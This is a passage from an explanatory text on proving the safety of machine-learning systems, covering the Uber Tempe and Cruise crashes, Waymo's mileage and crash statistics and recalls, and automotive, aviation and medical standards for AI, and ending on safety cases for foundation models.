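This resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's argument about aircraft and has the same weak point, the initial figure. There is no accepted way to calculate how many robustness proofs would justify 90% confidence. The standard form of the calculation also assumes that the network and the mix of situations stay the same. A software update breaks this assumption, and the first winter in a country with different road signs may break it too.

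## Automated driving: crashes, mileage and safety cases, 2016 to 2026

Companies put cars driven by deep networks on public roads before anyone had an accepted way to prove the networks safe. At first they relied on a person in the driver's seat to take over when the software made a mistake. Later some companies removed that person and cited the miles their cars had driven without serious harm.

### Six seconds in Tempe

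On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The only person in it was the operator, an Uber employee, who sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

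| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The system's classification | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
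| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator turned the steering wheel |

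The system detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash, but it failed to predict her path. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to measure her speed. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification of vehicle or bicycle lasted long enough, the software assumed that she would travel along her lane. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk by default. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

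With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised the danger but did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard again and left the operator to take over, without warning her. If it still could not avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

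The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. At 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. Even with no delay, the car would have lost only about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, before impact. Full braking on that road could in principle have stopped the car in about 21 metres, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Because brakes take a moment to build force, the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

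The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake computer could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, varying the woman's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. However, when the British test centre Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a closed track with a dummy, a standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

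### Which faults came from machine learning?

The changing classifications are the kind of mistake one would expect from a learned component. According to the NTSB, developers must expect such errors in an unfinished system and plan for them. The other technical faults came from engineers' decisions about what the car should do with a classification, and a conventional program could have had all of them.

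Anyone doing an ordinary hazard analysis could have found these faults before the crash by asking what the car would do if a classification kept changing, or if a person crossed between junctions. Uber's trainers had thought of the second case and used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom operators said they met routinely. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

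The division that developed the car had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in that role. In the autumn of 2017, the division cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

The changes Uber made after the crash did not require a network that was better at recognising pedestrians. Uber made the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, allow for jaywalking, and brake even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority, so the factory braking could stay on.

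### A person in the driver's seat

Uber's design depended on an attentive operator. The operator had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react.

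The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, its occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, so it had good reason to think others were doing the same.

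The operator's behaviour was an extreme case of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Making a machine more reliable may therefore make its supervisor less attentive. For example, if a car's software needs help once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in ten of these occasions, there will be a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and misses half of the occasions, there will be a dangerous mistake every 20,000 miles, which is only a twofold improvement.

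Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars raise the same problem, because they can steer and keep a safe distance but the driver must watch the road throughout. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes with Tesla's Autopilot switched on, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to investigate whether the change had worked.

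A supervising driver resembles a guard such as Elektra's safety bag, which checked each railway command, but engineers cannot rely on the driver to check anything. Asking people to concentrate does not make them reliable either. Uber's operators, for example, had been told to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and one foot above the brake.

### Cruise and the second movement

A driverless taxi also has to deal with the aftermath of a collision. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it drove towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

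Consultants hired by Cruise found that the taxi's software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise's cars were designed to pull over after some collisions to avoid blocking traffic. This is sensible after a minor collision between two cars but dangerous when someone is under the car. The system could not reliably distinguish these situations, so the safer choice was to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make this change.

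Cruise's handling of the facts did the company even more harm. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but its statements to the press described only the braking, and its first written report to NHTSA left the dragging out. Staff played a video of the crash to officials over an unreliable internet connection and did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had not seen that part of the video, which Cruise disputed, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. A law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that the company had deliberately tried to mislead regulators, but criticised its poor leadership and hostile attitude towards them.

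Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false one. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December. Regulators have to rely on an operator's own sensor records to learn what a driverless car did, so an incomplete report can invalidate any argument that the car is safe.

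### 275 million miles

Without a supervisor, how far must a car drive to prove that it is at least as safe as people? Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the formula for failure-free testing to road deaths. American drivers were then having about 1.09 fatal failures per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, it must drive

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = about 275 million miles

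without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before cars went on sale.

Demonstrating safety takes the fewest miles if no deaths occur. If deaths do occur, testers need to see about 96 of them to estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, because the relative uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the count (1.96/√96 = 0.2). At human drivers' death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

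Robotaxi fleets have grown much larger than the test fleets of 2016. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was driving over 4 million miles a week without a human driver when it published its analysis of 170 million miles. At that rate, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years.

Lorenzo Strigini, who had made the same kind of argument about aircraft in 1993, defended the RAND calculation when a member of an engineers' mailing list dismissed it as simplistic. Strigini (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the calculation, like the one by Zhao and his co-authors, assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo regularly changes both. If it updated its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. A month without a death would then show only that the death rate was below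 about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human average.

Engineers can count miles driven by an older version as safety evidence for a new one if they have good reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. This is hard to establish for learned software, because retraining a network to recognise one thing may change its response to others. It is similarly hard to apply miles from one city to another, where road layouts, weather and driving habits may differ.

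### Waymo's record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the number of Waymo crashes, assuming the human estimate is exact.

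| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human estimate | Reduction | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they agree with earlier results. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes one of these, a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles that found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The biggest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an estimated 340 for human drivers. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was only 48%, perhaps partly because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

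The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 220.6 million miles would lead to 2.4 expected deaths, with about a 9% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not yet have proved that Waymo matches human drivers on this measure, and Waymo's record is not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another car died. Waymo's software did not cause this crash, but the crash belongs in any count that ignores fault.

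### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo's own researchers designed the comparison with human drivers and published its methods in peer-reviewed papers. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports the company must file with NHTSA, so other researchers can check them. The estimates for human drivers come from police reports and official traffic figures, which Waymo adjusts to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

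Police never hear of many minor crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises its estimate of the human crash rate to match. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

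The estimate for human drivers covers people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and cars without modern safety equipment, so the comparison is with present traffic, as Waymo intends. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a different comparison, but there are no adequate public figures on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage. Waymo also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night.

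The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar overall conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It also points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates without similar figures from them. Hawkins reported in The Verge that some safety advocates consider even Waymo's data incomplete.

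The strength of the evidence varies greatly between cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area because it had none in any of them. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance, so the result is good evidence. In the Atlanta area they would have had only 1.2, and an average driver would have a 29% chance of having none. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 50 serious crashes in the human estimate, so the combined figure of 94% is a poor guide to results in a new city.

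It says nothing about freeways either, since the human estimates exclude them.

### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may cross in front of it. Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo's cars breaking this rule. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars. The recall consisted of a software update that Waymo had finished installing by 17 November, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had fixed the fault. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements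 and had received no citations since March.

At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Waymo's cars had no one in the driver's seat, but remote workers could still assist them, so the system still relied partly on human attention and judgement.

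Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In spring 2026 its cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks, HeadTopics reports. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, returned to freeways in July. In November three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct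 traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Nobody was hurt in the closed freeway lanes, so those incidents did not add to Waymo's injury statistics. Nor does a car passing a school bus when no child is in the way. A company could have an excellent crash rate while repeatedly taking a risk that will eventually kill someone. Regulators were right to act before that happened, which is consistent with the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles fell.

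Some of the other incidents resemble those in Tempe and, in 2023, San Francisco, because the system had the information it needed or responded in a way that seemed safe. In April 2026 a car in San Antonio detected that the water on a flooded road might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but a fleet that stops all at once can block a city's streets. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, taxis stopped at dead traffic lights, and one emergency vehicle could not get past for 40 minutes.

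### Crash data in a safety case

Mileage can support a safety case, but a company needs other evidence before its first driverless trip. In 2023 Waymo published its method for building such a case, in which the main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into three layers: faults in the equipment, mistakes in driving, and problems in running the service, such as a stranded passenger. It sets criteria for each layer, which the cars must meet before they can operate.

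Much of the evidence on automated driving comes from simulation. In one test, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. It puts both into the same developing collisions and counts how many each avoids. The modelled driver is a more demanding standard than the average driver, but the test covers only the situations chosen for simulation, and the model could be wrong.

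Before deployment, Waymo predicts how its cars will perform, and once they are in service it compares the prediction with their crash record and uses the result in its safety case. A close match increases confidence in the method as well as in the cars, which helps when the company has to approve an update that has not yet been driven on public roads. A poor match should lead Waymo to re-examine the safety case. The method also includes a review of whether the argument and its evidence are credible, which *Waymo Safety Methodology* calls a Case Credibility Assessment. Waymo does much of this work itself, and outsiders cannot judge the full case from a description of the method.

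The argument covers only a stated operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the cars are meant to work. Freeways were an extension of that domain, and 220 million miles could not show how the cars would respond at freeway speed to a lane closed with cones. The DMV let Waymo continue on surface streets and said it would reconsider the freeway ban once the company had shown that its cars could deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said it would gather that evidence by continuing to test on freeways with people behind the wheel.

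## How standards came to admit machine learning, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, was still based on the assumption that people write a car's software line by line. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how much of the standard made sense for a trained model.

The part on software lists 75 development techniques, of which 34 apply to the individual units that make up a program. About 40% of these 34 do not fit machine learning at all. One forbids using the same variable name for two purposes, which makes code easier to read, but a neural network has no variable names. Others would need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which engineers go through the code together. The rest carry over unchanged. For example, testers can still try inputs at the edge of the permitted range or inject faults by breaking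 links in the network.

A conventional testing technique can also become useless when applied to a neural network. Aviation standards require testers to measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because untested code may hide a mistake. In a neural network, every input exercises all the units to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

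Salay and his co-authors accepted that people may never be able to fully specify some functions, such as recognising a pedestrian. They recommended that the standard require conventional programming for functions that people can fully specify, and accept machine learning with partial requirements for the others. Their example of a partial requirement is that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall. A car that has estimated an object's height can use this rule to discard a false detection, but not to find a pedestrian whom the network has missed.

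They also advised against "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate units for engineers to examine, and any internal structure they find may change when they retrain it. They suggested that the standard state only the purpose of the unsuitable techniques, such as making the implementation clearer to people. This would admit new methods but leave more to the assessor's judgement, because it is harder to agree on whether a diagram makes a network clearer than on whether a variable name has two uses.

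A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software part requirement by requirement and added new ones where it found gaps. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

### Danger without a malfunction

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. If a low sun prevents a network from recognising a pedestrian, there may be no malfunction, because the camera, the computer and the code are all working as designed. Salay and colleagues gave another example, a driver who stops watching the road because the automation seems more capable than it is.

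ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, deals with such cases. Engineers assess whether the intended function is good enough for the situations a car will meet, including foreseeable misuse. They look for "triggering conditions", such as the low sun, and then improve the function or restrict where the car may drive. They also have to argue that few dangerous conditions remain undiscovered.

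Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet new kinds of difficulty with a rough method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose a car drives 50,000 km and meets 40 kinds of difficulty, 12 of them exactly once. The estimated rate of meeting a new kind is then 12 in 50,000 km, or about one every 4,200 km. If only one of the 40 had turned up exactly once, the estimate would be one every 50,000 km. The method assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and engineers cannot use it to predict whether the next new kind will be harmless.

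UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, covers autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular test. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, which connects ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers topics such as training data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued by a committee faster than a full standard.

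### One claim about a pedestrian detector

ISO 21448 focuses on situations on the road. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by researchers at the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021), concentrates instead on how developers produce a network. It describes six stages, each with its own evidence and a reusable pattern for that part of the safety argument.

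Suppose that a car maker wants to support this claim: on city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path before the car is within 30 metres, in at least 999 approaches out of 1,000. The stages would then look like this:

1. **Scope.** Engineers start from a safety requirement for the whole car, that it must brake for pedestrians. They state what the detector contributes to this and where the car will drive.
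2. **Requirements.** They turn that contribution into numbers. At 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres during a half-second reaction and 14 metres while braking at 7 m/s². It needs 21 metres, so a report at 30 metres leaves some margin. This calculation is evidence that the requirement is adequate.
3. **Data.** They list what the pictures must include, such as children, wheelchairs, umbrellas and people half hidden by parked vans, and check the collected pictures and their labels against the list. They keep some of the data away from the people who train the network.
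4. **Learning.** The developers train the network, record their choices and the reasons for them, and test it as they go.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the finished network on the reserved data. If it makes no late report in 3,000 separate approaches, they can claim one failure in 1,000 or fewer with 95% confidence. Three thousand frames of the same pedestrian would not do, because they all look much alike.
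6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network and check that the car's computer gives the same results as the one used for training. They also decide what the car should do when it gets dark or the camera fails.

Developers may return to an earlier stage after a bad result. If the network keeps missing people with umbrellas, for instance, they may need to collect more pictures or change the requirement.

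*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. The case follows the AMLAS process, which calls for 34 items of evidence, and publishing all of them lets outsiders look for weak points. But the system ran only in a simulator, so the case does not show that the detector would work on a real street.

AMLAS tells developers what to argue but not how much evidence is enough. If a million cars each have one approach a year, a rate of one late report per 1,000 approaches would produce 1,000 late reports a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the driver brakes anyway.

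### Letting a guard take over

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and surround it with better-assured components. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while it operates and switches control to a simpler backup before the network can cause an accident. Elektra's safety bag could keep trains safe by rejecting a command and leaving them stopped, but an aircraft's backup has to keep the aircraft flying.

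The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose a network flies one aircraft behind another and must stay at least 150 metres away. The gap is closing at 20 m/s, and the backup can reduce this speed by 2 m/s every second. The backup needs 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop the approach, plus 10 metres for a half-second delay, so the monitor has to switch when the aircraft are 260 metres apart.

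If the engineers more cautiously assume that the backup can manage only 1 m/s every second, the monitor switches at 360 metres. The backup then takes over in many situations that the network could have handled. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the choice of switching rule as an optimisation problem, where the aim is to keep the network in control as much as possible without endangering the aircraft.

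It cites a flight test in which Darren Cofer and colleagues flew a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance. Cofer's group had applied the same approach in 2020 to taxiing, which is easier because on the ground the backup can simply brake.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the precautions surrounding a neural network in a planned flight test of two aircraft in formation. The aircraft would stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, which rules out hitting the ground. The crews would plan every scenario and try it in simulation beforehand, and the lead aircraft would make only reasonable manoeuvres. If conditions went outside the expected range, the human pilots of both aircraft would take control and end the test. A successful flight would support using the guard under these conditions, but would provide little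 evidence about its use at a crowded airport or with a pilot who had no warning.

A guard also needs its own reliable measurements. In a formation, the other aircraft can transmit its position, but pedestrians don't transmit theirs, so a guard for a pedestrian detector has to detect pedestrians too. Salay and colleagues suggested using several recognisers with different models and training data, and treating disagreement as a warning. This does not help when they all miss the same person, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs is a reason to expect that this will sometimes happen.

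### Planned updates to medical devices

Medical device regulators authorised AI-enabled devices before the engineering standards were settled. By the end of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,000 such devices that it had authorised. Its main difficulty was that it authorises a particular version of a program, but makers want to keep improving their programs, as the two versions of Transpara show.

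In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" recommends three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a program that reads mammograms, the plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from a new X-ray machine, provided the retrained program finds at least as many cancers as the old one on a reserved test set and raises no more false alarms. The maker could then release the update without a new application. The maker could not use the plan to let the program dismiss mammograms that no radiologist has seen, because that would change the program's purpose.

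The law is binding and the guidance is not, but a maker that wants to avoid a new application must follow its authorised plan.

The protocol has to limit repeated attempts. Suppose an inadequate version has a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test by luck. If the maker tests 14 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If the maker reuses the same data, its developers may gradually fit the program to the test.

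### IEC 61508 and the AI Act

IEC 61508, the general standard for industry, has changed more slowly. The International Electrotechnical Commission has circulated drafts of a third edition. Until the new edition replaces the 2010 one, the 1998 advice against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above remains.

A companion document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, appeared in January 2024. It sorts AI techniques into three classes by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Developers can assure Class I techniques by existing methods, as they might a small, readable set of rules. Class II techniques need additional methods, such as a guard or extra tests, to make up for what the standards cannot cover. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. This classification is more useful than the single entry on AI from 1998. But TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements,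 so ISO and the IEC began work on a specification, TS 22440, to supply them.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, control of training data and human oversight. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

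Aircraft come under separate rules. The Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to work the requirements into its own regulations.

### Aviation's two routes

EASA began with general principles. It sorts AI systems into three levels by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them under their oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. In its March 2024 guidance for Levels 1 and 2, EASA asks applicants for "learning assurance". Much as in AMLAS, applicants show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network will perform well enough on new inputs.

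On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed its first general AI rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency promised a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period on the first proposal ended in March 2026, but that as of September EASA had neither responded to the comments nor issued the second proposal. In June 2026 EASA also proposed extending its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

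The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours existing procedures wherever they work and proposes to begin with low-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training has ended, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and expects to approve only learned AI at first.

One of the projects is a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the function is at DAL D, the lowest level with any safety requirements. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy its regulations. Bezzecchi and his two co-authors call the project a "valuable pathfinder", though one of them, Cofer, works for Collins. Agreeing on a method is less than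 approving a product, but other applicants can learn from the agreement.

A joint standard might bring the two routes together. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing one since 2019, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. An earlier EUROCAE page gave the end of 2025 as the publication date, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December.

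The two regulators also want different things from the standard. EASA needs it in time for its new rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process. It wants applicants to measure the finished network and report, for example, its expected error, how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input, and how it behaves outside its intended conditions.

Testing the finished network is more direct than judging the process that produced it, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. But the testing required soon becomes impractical. Aviation tolerates the kind of failure associated with DAL C about once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that 300,000 hours of testing without a failure could support. At DAL B the tolerable rate is about once in 10 million hours, so the test would take 30 million. For the stricter levels, engineers would therefore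 need good reasons from the design and the process to expect few failures, and nobody has agreed on what those reasons would be for a network.

The draft covers only DAL C and D. EASA also excludes networks at DAL A and B for now, citing limited experience and a lack of accepted techniques. EASA refuses to relax the requirements just because a network is a small part of a larger system.

The documents differ greatly in force:

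| Document | Status late in 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| AMLAS and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Draft |
| EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| EASA's extension of it to Level 3 | Draft |
| EASA's general AI rules | Draft |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft |
| FAA roadmap | Guidance |
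| US law on planned changes to medical devices | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### Waiting for the first approval

In its first AI roadmap, in 2020, EASA expected the first approvals of AI that assists flight crews to come in 2025. The leading candidate came from Daedalean, a Swiss company whose network looks for other aircraft and birds in camera images and alerts the pilot of a small aeroplane. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the company expected certification by early 2025.

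In October 2025 AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no regulator had certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that practical testing of the new concepts began only with his company's application, which the European and American regulators were examining at the same time. Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, then said a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

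EASA met part of its goal by having a framework for certifying a Level 1 system in place before 2025 began, as Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. But when EASA (2026) described its progress to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules and did not list an approved system. EASA may have approved a system without mentioning it, though an approval would have been an obvious thing to report.

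The delay does not show that Daedalean's detector is unsafe. A pilot who also looks out of the window may well be safer with it. If so, each year of waiting leads to collisions that it could have prevented. But the detector could also make pilots look out less, much as computer prompts may have changed how radiologists read mammograms. EASA told the same conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked regulators to check whether the role expected of that person is realistic.

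## General-purpose models and safety cases, 2023 to 2026

Daedalean's detector has one task, so an assessor can ask how often it misses an aircraft, but customers use a general-purpose language model for many tasks, such as writing programs, answering questions and summarising documents. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers call it a foundation model because other people build products on it, and a frontier model if it is among the most capable of its time.

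### A component without a stated use

Engineers make an autopilot safe in eight steps, the first five of which concern its surroundings and what could go wrong there. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a foundation model can hardly carry out these five, because it doesn't know where customers will use the model. A numerical error that is a nuisance in a holiday plan can kill in a drug dose. The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it judges software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

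The hazard analysis therefore falls to whoever builds the product, such as a company that supplies hospitals. Such a company can study the wards but often cannot inspect the model, and even the model's developer cannot explain in detail how it reaches an answer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to these companies. A developer might claim, for example, that the model omits a number stated in the source document in fewer than one summary in 1,000. But the rate would depend on the documents being summarized, and the developer has not seen the hospital's documents.

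The model may also change after the hospital has assessed it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, while the provider of a language model may update it without notice. When the maker of a medical device follows an authorised plan for changes, it both makes and tests each change. When a provider updates a language model, the hospital's safety case becomes outdated through a change the hospital did not make.

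Even a fixed model behaves differently with different instructions, documents and tools, so tests of the model alone show only part of what a product built on it will do. Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and can't list those in a specification beforehand.

### One claim about a hospital assistant

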